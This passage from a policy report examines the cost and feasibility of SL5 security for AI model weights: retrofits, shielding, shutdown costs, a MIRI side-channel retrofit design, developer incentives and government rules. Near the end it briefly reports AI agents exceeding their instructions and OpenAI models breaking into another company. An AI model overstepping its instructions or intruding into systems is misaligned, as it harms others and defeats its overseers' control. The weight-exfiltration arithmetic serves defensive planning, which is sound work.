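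Harris and Harris draw their evidence from interviews. One unnamed security expert, who often works with leading developers, estimated that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years. He thought that moving from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings, and several specialists in physical and personnel security agreed. Harris and Harris are most definite about TEMPEST protection, which they say operators cannot add to existing sites to an appropriate standard. Some of the defenses they list, such as a minimum distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment, would indeed be hard to add to a finished hall.

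However, they describe no site that tried to retrofit and failed. They also want the government to fund experimental retrofits alongside new buildings, starting with as little as one accelerator or a group of eight. They expect some or all of these projects to fall short, but the proposal would make little sense if they were sure every retrofit was hopeless.

The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) says that its long-lead capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice", which leaves open a retrofit that takes years. This claim is based on how long it takes to construct facilities, procure hardware and develop an organization's skills, not on an assessment of a particular site. The standard asks builders to include TEMPEST measures in the original construction as far as practicable.

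IAPS makes the mildest claim, that early design is simpler, more cost-effective and "sometimes necessary". Experience with ordinary datacenters offers some support for this. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Report* (2025) puts security budgets at about 5 percent of construction cost and finds that cutting them tends to lead to retrofits later. In one of its examples, installers had mounted cameras meant to recognize faces 18 feet (5.5 meters) up. Operators can upgrade such equipment in working buildings, and ASIS International's *Strategies to Upgrade or Retrofit Existing Data Center Security Systems* advises them to plan the work carefully to limit disruption. But moving a camera is much easier than shielding a running rack, so this experience can't settle the dispute about SL5.

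### Ten protections compared

Protections differ widely in how easily they can be retrofitted, so the table sorts ten of them by what an operator has to change. The downtimes are rough estimates based on the kind of work involved, because nobody has published measurements from an SL5 upgrade.

| What changes | Protection | Work needed | Downtime | Does a partial version help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
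| Configuration | Access rules | New permissions; vetting and training | Almost none for machines; months for staff | Yes, every account removed helps |
| Configuration | Cap on outbound data | Find every exit and set limits; SL5 also needs limiting hardware | Minutes to hours per link | Yes, if it covers every exit |
| Equipment | Data diodes | Replace two-way links and adapt software that expects replies | Hours per link | Yes, link by link |
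| Equipment | Paired encryptors | Two devices at each end of a link between sites | Hours per link | Yes, one is better than none |
| Equipment | Shielded racks | Enclosures, filters, new pipe and cable entries | Days to weeks per rack | Yes, a weaker shield shortens the range |
| Building | Continuous barrier | Close every gap in walls, floor and ceiling | Weeks to months per hall | A little, since intruders look for the gap |
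| Building | Separate power and cooling | New feeds, pumps, pipes and controls | Days to switch over, if there is room to build alongside | Yes, separate controls and spares help |
| Building | Distance from the fence | Buy neighboring land | None | Yes, and shielding can replace some distance |
| Silicon | Memory isolation | Replace the accelerators | Days to weeks per hall, after a wait of years for the design | Yes, current chips have a weaker form |
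| Silicon | Tamper protection | Replace the accelerators | The same | Yes, locked and alarmed racks help |

Anthropic added its outbound limits to existing computing environments without constructing anything, which is good evidence that configuration changes work on a running system. The hardware cap in the SL5 Standard takes more work, because engineers must put a device on every route out. Access rules hardly affect the machines, but they can stop people from working. For example, an operator that introduces the two-person rule before it has vetted enough staff may have nobody qualified to enter the hall.

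Data diodes and encryptors are fairly easy to add because they sit at the edges of a network. Engineers can install the device beside the old link, test it and switch over. A shielded rack is much harder to add. Its enclosure needs floor space that the designers may have given to aisles, the floor has to support the extra weight, and plumbers have to reroute the cooling water through narrow tubes. An older hall may hold fewer racks afterwards.

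The barrier around a Red Zone has to include the floor, which is difficult to reach beneath thousands of heavy racks. Existing walls are less of a problem, since brick or concrete can be acceptable under the US rules for SCIFs. If there is space, an operator that cannot close every gap in a hall could build a new enclosed room inside it.

A datacenter's owner may be unable to add distance around it if a public road or another owner's building is next to the site. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) advises developers to involve security staff before they buy land, because measures that compensate for a bad site can be prohibitively expensive. Extra distance is more valuable against intruders and vehicles than against radio leaks, which metal shielding reduces more effectively. Moving the fence from 50 to 100 meters away weakens a leaked signal by only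 6 decibels, while even foil in a wall can weaken it by several times as many.

If a developer only needs to run its best model securely, the operator can also reduce the work by converting just one hall and cutting that hall's network connections to the rest of the site. This doesn't work for a training run that needs the whole site.

Two problems remain even after a complete upgrade. The first is that an attacker may have entered the site before the operator secured it. An air gap would cut the attacker's connection but leave any planted component in place, and if the attacker has already copied the weights, no later protection can undo that. The second is that the operator may lack records of who handled its equipment, and inspecting a machine after two years of service cannot show whether someone has already used it to leak a key.

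Operators need other controls to compensate for equipment they cannot replace. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the industry had no time to move its supply chain to the United States and would need such controls in any case. Comer and Young's objection to adding controls to general-purpose systems applies strongly here, because a retrofit usually keeps the general-purpose servers and their complicated software.

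### Chips are replaced, but the site remains

Chips are the hardest part of a datacenter to alter, but they are among the easiest to replace, and operators already buy new accelerators every few years. The land, grid connection and building shell stay in use much longer, so a poorly placed building can remain a problem for longer than an insecure chip.

The hypothetical one-gigawatt site from the cost estimates has $15 billion of construction and $35 billion of computing equipment that lasts four years. The operator will replace that equipment, 70 percent of its original investment, within four years anyway, and it can also move accelerators to another site. If the site were unavailable for the developer's most sensitive work, the operator would lose at most part of the value of the $15 billion of construction, because the building could still serve older models to customers.

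Waiting for the normal replacement cycle helps less if the need is urgent. A site that opened in 2026 would get its next accelerators around 2030, after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Replacing the original accelerators after two years would give up half of their useful life, worth $17.5 billion, minus whatever the operator recovers by selling them or using them elsewhere. Early replacement would also require a supplier with secure accelerators to sell.

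The best time to add filters, enclosures and floor shielding is when racks are being replaced. The hall is partly empty then, and newer racks often need different cooling and power connections anyway. Doing all the work at once adds less downtime than a separate upgrade would.

### What a shutdown costs

Closing the whole site leaves about $0.73 billion worth of computing equipment unused each month ($35 billion spread over 48 months), not counting lost revenue. A six-month closure wastes about $4.4 billion, and a full year wastes $8.75 billion.

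A staged upgrade, in which the operator closes one part of the site at a time, seems an obvious way to save money. Whether it does depends on how many halls the builders can work on at once. Suppose the site has ten equal halls and each needs three months of work. The loss is

unused equipment = $0.73 billion × (halls closed / 10) × months closed

| Method | Time to finish | Unused equipment |
|---|---|---|
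| Close the whole site; crews work on two halls at a time | 15 months | $10.9 billion |
| Close and upgrade two halls at a time | 15 months | $2.2 billion |
| Close the whole site; crews work on all ten halls at once | 3 months | $2.2 billion |

Upgrading the halls in stages saves $8.7 billion over shutting them all down at once if the operator has crews for only two halls at a time, because the other eight keep running. If it can find crews for all ten, a full shutdown leaves equipment idle for no more total time than a staged upgrade and finishes a year earlier. Vetted electricians and shielding specialists are probably scarce enough to make a staged upgrade more realistic.

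The same reasoning applies to smaller jobs. If fitting a shield puts each rack out of use for a week, the total loss is about $170 million whether the operator does the work in one month or over two years.

Upgrading in stages has drawbacks that the table leaves out. For more than a year, a training run that needs all ten halls has to either stop or continue on eight. Upgrading systems that serve the whole site, such as the main power intake or the network core, may still require a complete shutdown. Builders also have to work next to running machines, which gives an attacker a good reason to recruit one of the builders. The operator should therefore finish upgrading a hall and separate it from the remaining construction before bringing protected weights into it.

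### A retrofit that accepts small leaks

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed public design for a retrofit, but its purpose is quite different from SL5's. It is designed for a hypothetical international agreement that limits how countries may use AI chips. An inspecting body would monitor the network cables of a datacenter whose owner it doesn't trust. The owner might try to send data around the monitors by radio, sound, power line or hidden fiber, and might even have transmitters hidden inside the servers.

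MIRI does not try to stop every leak. It allows a few thousand bits per second, which is too slow for most secret training or for moving large models. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 1 byte each would take more than three years to pass through. This tolerance makes the defenses much cheaper. The calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data through a noisy channel:

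C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal power at the receiver, and N is the noise power. A defender can reduce C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To limit a channel 1 gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the signal must be about 1.4 million times (62 decibels) weaker than the noise.

Operators can combine metal shielding with jamming. If metal between two racks weakens a hidden transmitter's signal by 40 decibels, jamming aimed at the receiving rack has to supply the remaining 22 decibels, so it must be about 160 times as powerful as the transmitter. Combining the two helps less against a receiver outside the enclosure, because the metal then weakens the jamming as well as the signal.

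The example design encloses each group of eight NVIDIA Blackwell racks, and most of its parts can go around existing machines:

- Sheet metal covers at least five sides of the group, and more metal separates the racks. Cables, water and air enter through passages with at least two right-angled bends.
- Radio jammers inside the enclosure drown out hidden signals. The inspectors know the pattern of the noise, so their own sensors can subtract it and listen for transmissions underneath.
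- Filters block fast signals on the power cables. Commercial filters let slower ones through, which MIRI estimates could carry up to 4.3 million bits per second across the 64 cables of one group, so the design adds noise to the cables too.
- Cooling water falls through air into a transparent tank, which breaks the column of water that could otherwise carry sound or electrical signals.
- Equipment belonging to the inspectors receives the light from each outgoing fiber and sends the data on with fresh light, which removes anything hidden in the original beam.

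Guards and cameras protect these defenses from tampering. Inspectors also arrive without warning and take some machines apart.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks, which are $4 million each. A gigawatt site with 3,557 racks would have about 445 groups, so its parts would cost roughly $16 million to $67 million. The site would lose more than that by leaving its equipment unused for three days. The estimate assumes that the parts are mass-produced for AI datacenters worldwide, and it excludes guards, inspections and installation downtime. Each inspection that destroyed ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars.

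These figures are preliminary because they come from a three-week research project and nobody has built a prototype. The price of mass-produced power filters is especially uncertain. MIRI expects parties to an agreement to build a prototype and attack it before relying on the design.

Even if the design works, it is a poor substitute for SL5 shielding because it tolerates small leaks. At 5,000 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a twentieth of a second. Leaks from different groups can also add up. If all 445 groups leaked at that rate, 2 terabytes of weights could get out in about 83 days, or in five days with sixteenfold compression. This is an upper limit, because an attacker would need a working transmitter and receiver for every group and a way past the outer perimeter. An operator worried about theft would still have to limit the total leakage from the whole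 site.

A spy also has less to fear from detection than the cheater in MIRI's scenario. The cheater loses if inspectors catch it once, because the agreement may collapse or bring penalties. A spy who steals a key has succeeded even if the theft is later discovered, and the government behind it can deny involvement. MIRI's problem is harder in another respect, because its adversary owns the building and chooses the servers. An operator defending its own site can exclude most hidden transmitters by controlling who touches the machines.

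Parts of the design could be useful to an operator that can't afford racks with 100 decibels of shielding. Enclosing eight racks together requires fewer doors and filters than enclosing each one separately, and sensors might detect a transmitter that an insider has planted. The design is evidence that existing sites can have useful protection from side channels, but not much evidence that they can reach the full TEMPEST standard.

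### Preparing for a change within six months

An operator that is still designing a site has a middle option between building it to SL5 at once and hoping to retrofit it later. It can include everything that would be slow to add, run the site normally, and switch to SL5 when it decides that a model needs the protection. This is the SL5 Task Force's aim, and Thiergart and colleagues allow six months for the switch. The Institute for Security and Technology gives three to six months on its project page and one to three months on its page *Lisa Thiergart*. The differences suggest that these figures are goals without a detailed schedule to support them.

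Six months is too short to install everything in a full site. At two days per rack, 20 teams would need almost a year to put shields on 3,557 racks. Twice as many teams could just meet the deadline, but a site that wants to leave only quick changes for those six months needs most of these provisions from the start:

- Enough land for rings of controlled space around the building, and a guard post from which guards can reach any hall in five minutes.
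- Continuous metal in the floors, walls and ceilings of the halls that may become weight enclaves, with a few well-marked openings for pipes and cables.
- Floors strong enough for shielded racks, wider spacing between them, and room for filters.
- Separate power feeds, cooling loops and controls for those halls, or at least valves, switches and empty space that let engineers separate them quickly.
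- Few network exits, each with a place for a hardware cap, and protected conduits between buildings.
- Accelerators that already contain the necessary circuits, even if the operator leaves some features off to save speed.
- Inspection records for critical equipment from the day it arrived.

Staff and software also need to be ready before the switch. The operator should have enough people with the highest clearance, and researchers should have practiced working without interactive access to the weights. Engineers need a tested and signed version of every program that will run in an enclave. Otherwise, research may stop even if the building is ready in six months.

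Nobody has published a price for these provisions. If they added 5 percent to the $15 billion construction budget, they would cost $750 million, about as much as leaving the equipment unused for a month. At that price, they would pay for themselves if the operator later made the switch and they shortened the shutdown by more than a month. The metal in the floor is probably the best provision to install in advance, because builders can lay it cheaply before the racks arrive but can hardly reach the floor afterwards.

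Weights held on an ordinary network may already have been stolen before the switch, so the developer has to decide to switch at least six months before it starts training the model it wants to protect. Timing a complete changeover on one of the SL5 team's mock datacenters, which MATS describes, would test the six-month estimate better than making another estimate.

### Impossible, too slow or too expensive

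A few protections are physically impossible to add to an existing datacenter. Operators cannot add an encryption circuit to a finished chip, recover a stolen copy of the weights, or inspect a machine before its first use if it has already been used. A site surrounded by roads and other people's buildings may have no room to put more distance between the datacenter and its surroundings.

More often, a protection can be added, but not soon enough. New accelerators, large transformers and vetted staff can all take longer to obtain than a developer is willing to wait. The SL5 Standard's warning about short notice is best read this way. Whether a retrofit is too slow depends on the developer's deadline. One that takes until 2031 is too late for a developer that needs SL5 in 2028, but may suit one that expects to need it later.

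Other retrofits could cost nearly as much as a new building, or more. Suppose an upgrade closes the hypothetical site for a year and needs construction work worth half of the original $15 billion, or $7.5 billion. Adding $8.75 billion for unused equipment brings the total to $16.25 billion. A new secure shell, with the 25 percent premium assumed earlier, would cost $18.75 billion, so the retrofit looks slightly cheaper.

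But a developer that is expanding needs new sites anyway, so securing the next one adds only the $3.75 billion premium, and the old site keeps working. Even a staged upgrade, with $2.2 billion of unused equipment, would be cheaper only if its construction work cost less than about $1.6 billion, or a tenth of the original budget. New diodes, encryptors and access rules could easily cost less than that, but a full set of barriers, shields and separate power systems would probably cost more.

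On these assumptions, an expanding developer that wants full SL5 should usually build it into its next site and give the existing one the cheaper protections. That doesn't help a developer whose most capable model is already running in an ordinary building. Such a developer can tighten access, cap network traffic, separate the network, and perhaps convert one hall within a year or so. These measures would make theft slower and riskier but fall short of SL5.

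## Who would pay for this security, and should building start before it is needed?

On the rough figures above, SL5 protection would add about a sixth to the cost of a new site. Whether a developer would pay for it depends partly on who would be harmed without it. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden fault in a model to exploit in wartime. The fault doesn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it, but an army or a power company that relies on the model could lose a great deal.

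### Why a developer would spend too little

A developer that considers only its own losses will buy a protection if

r × D > C

Here r is the reduction in the probability of a theft, D is what a theft would cost the developer, and C is the price of the protection. The protection is worth its price to society if r × (D + E) > C, where E is the harm a theft would do to everyone else.

Suppose protecting a $50 billion site costs $8.6 billion and cuts the chance of a theft over the site's life by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion, the protection is worth $2 billion to the developer and $12 billion to society as a whole. The developer would turn it down, even though it is worth more to society than it costs. The loss figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a theft would cost everyone else.

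Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) argue in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that developers may see security as a costly constraint and have even less reason to invest in it if they think their competitors are not doing so.

One developer's spending also achieves less if its competitors have similar models. Suppose three developers have equally good models and each has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights, independently of the others. A rival state then has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one of the models. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5 percent, the state's chance falls only to 39 percent. If all three do so, it falls to 14 percent.

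One argument for leaving security to the market is that, as Mitch and colleagues point out, leading developers already want to protect their intellectual property and have the money and expertise to do it. Strict rules could also shut out smaller companies and help foreign competitors that don't face them. There is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing great harm to society, so the argument for rules depends on a forecast. But commercial incentives probably produce better defenses against criminals than against states, because a company soon feels the cost of a ransom demand but may never learn that an intelligence service has copied its model.

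### Rules, contracts or public money

Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed people in government, AI and cybersecurity. They describe and rate four ways to get developers to do more.

| Approach | What makes developers comply | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new law, inspections and penalties | High | High |
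| Approval for federal use | The wish to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Reputation | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers think only enforced standards offer strong protection against state attackers. Developers would pay for that protection and could pass some of the cost on to customers.

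Nevo proposes that the public pay for much of this security. Under his national program, the White House would coordinate the defense, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. They would study whether existing sites could reach SL5 before building any pilots. The government would own the full-scale sites and run them in partnership with companies, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

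His plan also covers testing a site against a state-level attacker, which no company can do alone. The National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and employees' credentials.

Public money makes sense if most of the benefit goes to the public, but it would also subsidize some of the world's richest companies. Under the proposal, which is not binding, a developer would have to run its most valuable model in a government-owned building.

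### When should building start?

Harris and Harris want construction to begin now because a site takes years to build and they expect political support to come too late. But a full-scale site designed today would have to follow a preliminary standard and use accelerators that lack some of the required circuits, so its owner could pay for the wrong building. A pilot carries less of this risk and would reveal design mistakes while they are still cheap to correct.

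The SL5 Task Force would spend early only on protections that take years to put in place, and leave the rest until a developer decides it needs them. Nevo calls this "optionality" and argues that it doesn't in itself slow AI development.

As a rough calculation, suppose preparation costs $0.75 billion now, a later switch to SL5 costs another $9 billion, and there is a 50 percent chance of needing it. The expected cost is 0.75 + 0.5 × 9 = $5.25 billion, compared with $8.6 billion for full protection from the start. But the switch might come too late to prevent a theft. If the theft would cost $50 billion, preparation alone is no longer cheaper once the chance of switching too late, in cases where SL5 is needed, exceeds about 13 percent. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether a developer can recognize the need early and complete the switch in six months, which nobody has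 publicly tried.

Preparation also does not solve the incentive problem. A developer with SL5-ready halls will still fall behind competitors when it puts its researchers behind an air gap, so it may keep postponing the switch. A law or contract specifying when it must switch would make the early spending more useful.

IAPS recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and adds levels until it covers attacks by states. A baseline would help soon, since RAND expects the SL3 controls to take a year at most. Governments could write it into purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are. The danger is that developers would build in the same order. A developer that waits for the final phase before planning its walls and chips will get them years after it needs them.

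These three positions are more alike than they seem, and they come from a small group of connected people. Nevo was the first-named author of RAND's 2024 report, and one of the two people who wrote the IAPS report is now the first-named author of RAND's study of research secrets. Their agreement that work should begin early is therefore weaker evidence than the same advice from unconnected groups would be.

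Some security practitioners expect developers to reject full isolation and strict supply-chain rules, install something weaker and describe it as equivalent. The SL5 Standard already gives some grounds for this worry, because it calls its enclaves air-gapped although they have a network connection, and it lets a company certify its own site. Others, including some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024, doubt that even the full measures would work.

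One reply is that SL5 was never meant to guarantee security, and a defense that sometimes fails can still force an attacker to spend more, take longer and risk exposure. RAND also argues that secure inference sites can be built with proven technology. The doubt about adoption is harder to answer, because no leading developer has publicly accepted the strictest rules for its research. Governments accept comparable rules for their own secrets, so adoption seems more likely at a site that a government owns or pays for.

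### Could research ideas leak anyway?

Even perfect protection of model weights would not stop an employee from telling someone about a training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal such methods, which they call algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted rated recruiting insiders and other ways of exploiting people or weak procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

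The researchers define five insight security levels to match the same five classes of attacker. Their main defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets into groups so that few people know more than one. The highest two levels ask a lot of a company's buildings and staff:

| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Air-gapped production networks, no wireless internet in secure areas | Complete isolation, with strict procedures for moving information between compartments |
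| Building | Radio shielding, soundproof rooms, masking noise on windows | Isolated, hardened and shielded facilities, possibly several |
| Staff | Two-person access to the most sensitive material, strict travel rules, compulsory vacations | No remote work, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one top compartment |
| Suppliers | Independent checks on hardware | Separate purchasing channels for different compartments |

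Compulsory vacations can expose a spy whose scheme needs daily attention. The ban on working in two top compartments would probably harm research the most, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the higher security levels to plan now for the measures that take a long time, including buildings and staff vetting.

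Leaked ideas limit what a secure datacenter can achieve, but they are a weak reason not to build one. If better methods keep halving the computing needed to train an equally capable model about every eight months, as they did up to 2023, a rival 16 months behind in methods needs four times as much computing as the leader. Stealing the methods would remove that disadvantage, but the rival would still have to train a model. Stealing the weights would let it skip the training. Protecting weights is therefore most useful against a state that is short of chips.

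A developer can also choose different security levels for its weights and its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Protecting the methods without the weights makes less sense, since weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

### How long does a stolen model stay useful?

If a model will be outdated in a year, protecting it for ten looks wasteful. The eight-month trend gives a rough measure of how fast its value falls. If V₀ is the cost of training an equally good model today, then after t months the cost is

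V = V₀ × 2^(−t/8)

A model that would cost $1 billion to reproduce today would cost about $125 million in two years. Cheaper chips would lower the figure further, although the trend may have changed since 2023.

As the cost of replacing a model's weights falls, delaying a thief becomes more valuable to the defender. A thief who needs 231 days to copy 2 terabytes through a 100-kilobyte-per-second cap ends up with weights worth about 52 percent of their original replacement cost, while one who compresses them sixteenfold and finishes in 14 days still gets about 96 percent. The defender's task also becomes more realistic, because the weights need protection for less time. A developer that wants an 80 percent chance of keeping a model safe for two years has to hold the risk of theft below about 0.9 percent a month. If eight months are enough, it can tolerate 2.8 percent a month.

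But replacement cost measures only what a thief saves and leaves out what it can do with the model. If a model can find serious software flaws or help design a weapon, a copy with its safety training removed will still have those abilities in three years. Defenders may have fixed some of the flaws by then, but probably not all. A state could also study its copy for inputs that make the model fail, and use them against an army or company that still runs the original. It could train its own models on the stolen model's answers too, so part of the stolen model's value would carry over to later models.

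The argument based on a model's falling value is therefore strongest for ordinary commercial models. It is weak for a model with dangerous abilities, and weaker still for one that can automate AI research, because a rival might need only a few months' use of it to catch up.

### What governments have decided

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI datacenters. Guo and Tomlinson wrote the draft NIST SP 800-239 partly in response. They recommend measures such as checking every request, even those from inside the network, human approval for critical actions, and hardware roots of trust. They mention air gaps and limits on outgoing data as options for some sites. The comment period ended on September 25, 2026, and no revised version appears to have followed.

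The draft is voluntary for private companies, and NIST's guidelines don't automatically apply to the government's national security systems. The draft could still become legally binding. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements in federal contracts.

The Foundation for American Innovation found that current datacenter standards mostly assume an operator can inspect traffic at the edge of a network, but training sends enormous volumes of data among accelerators inside the network. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding AI-specific instructions, as the SL5 Standard does.

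Congress has gone further than NIST, but only for the military. Section 1513 of the defense policy act for 2026 requires the Department of Defense to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the department must then add the framework to its contract rules, so it will bind companies that develop, store or host AI for the military. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) says the department must weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits. Section 6601 is more direct and, according to Lawfare, requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by nation-states.

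In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices concern AI agents that exceed their instructions, as in the Hugging Face incident.

| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Does it address state-level attackers? |
|---|---|---|
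| AI Action Plan | It guides agencies, not developers | Yes, as an aim for military and intelligence sites |
| Defense act, section 1513 | Military AI contractors, once the department writes the rules | Depends on those rules |
| Defense act, section 6601 | The NSA has to write guidance | Yes |
| Foundation for American Innovation's analysis | No | In part; it identifies gaps but sets no SL5 controls |
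| NIST SP 800-239 draft | No | In part; it leaves out buildings, power, cooling and staff |
| October 2026 incident practices | No | No, except where the same controls happen to help |

A general mandate looks unlikely in the near future. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary cooperation with leading developers and expressly ruled out using it for mandatory licensing (Mondaq, *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*). The 2027 defense authorization act is unfinished. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes two AI measures in the House committee's bill, a program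 for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models faster, neither of which would require an SL5 site.

### Sites abroad

Power shortages and slow permits are pushing some construction outside the West, where IAPS considers datacenters especially vulnerable. A host government can send officials into a building, pressure local staff and control the power supply. The site may also be within range of an enemy. After attacking Amazon's Gulf datacenters in March 2026, Iran threatened a $30 billion Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Iran did not carry out the threatened strike.

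The United States can influence these sites because they need its permission to import advanced chips. IAPS proposes making security a condition of export licenses. Two earlier policies took a similar approach, though neither required security close to SL5. In 2024 the Commerce Department began to offer foreign datacenters advance approval for chip imports if they passed a security review. A broader rule of January 2025 would have attached security conditions to many large exports, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

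The European standards body ETSI has a technical specification that is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) lists requirements such as checks on startup software, isolation between users of the same accelerator and a ban on remote access to the most powerful accounts. These are sensible basics, but they don't cover shielding, guards or tampering in a factory.

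### What developers have promised

Developers' commitments fall well short of SL5. In 2025 Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He found no specific security measures or benchmarks in OpenAI's commitments for comparably dangerous models. Either company may have strengthened its plans since. Anthropic gave no date for reaching the state-level protection it expects to need.

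OpenAI has at least shown that security requirements can interrupt its work. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It halted internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The halt is consistent with its Preparedness Framework.

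The halt is evidence that a leading developer will accept some delay for security, even while its competitors continue. It is weaker evidence that a developer would accept SL5. OpenAI acted a few weeks after its models had broken into another company, which gave it an urgent reason that a hidden foreign spy would not. It also began releasing Astra on September 3, less than a month after the announcement, whereas moving research behind an air gap would slow a developer's work for as long as the model needed protection.
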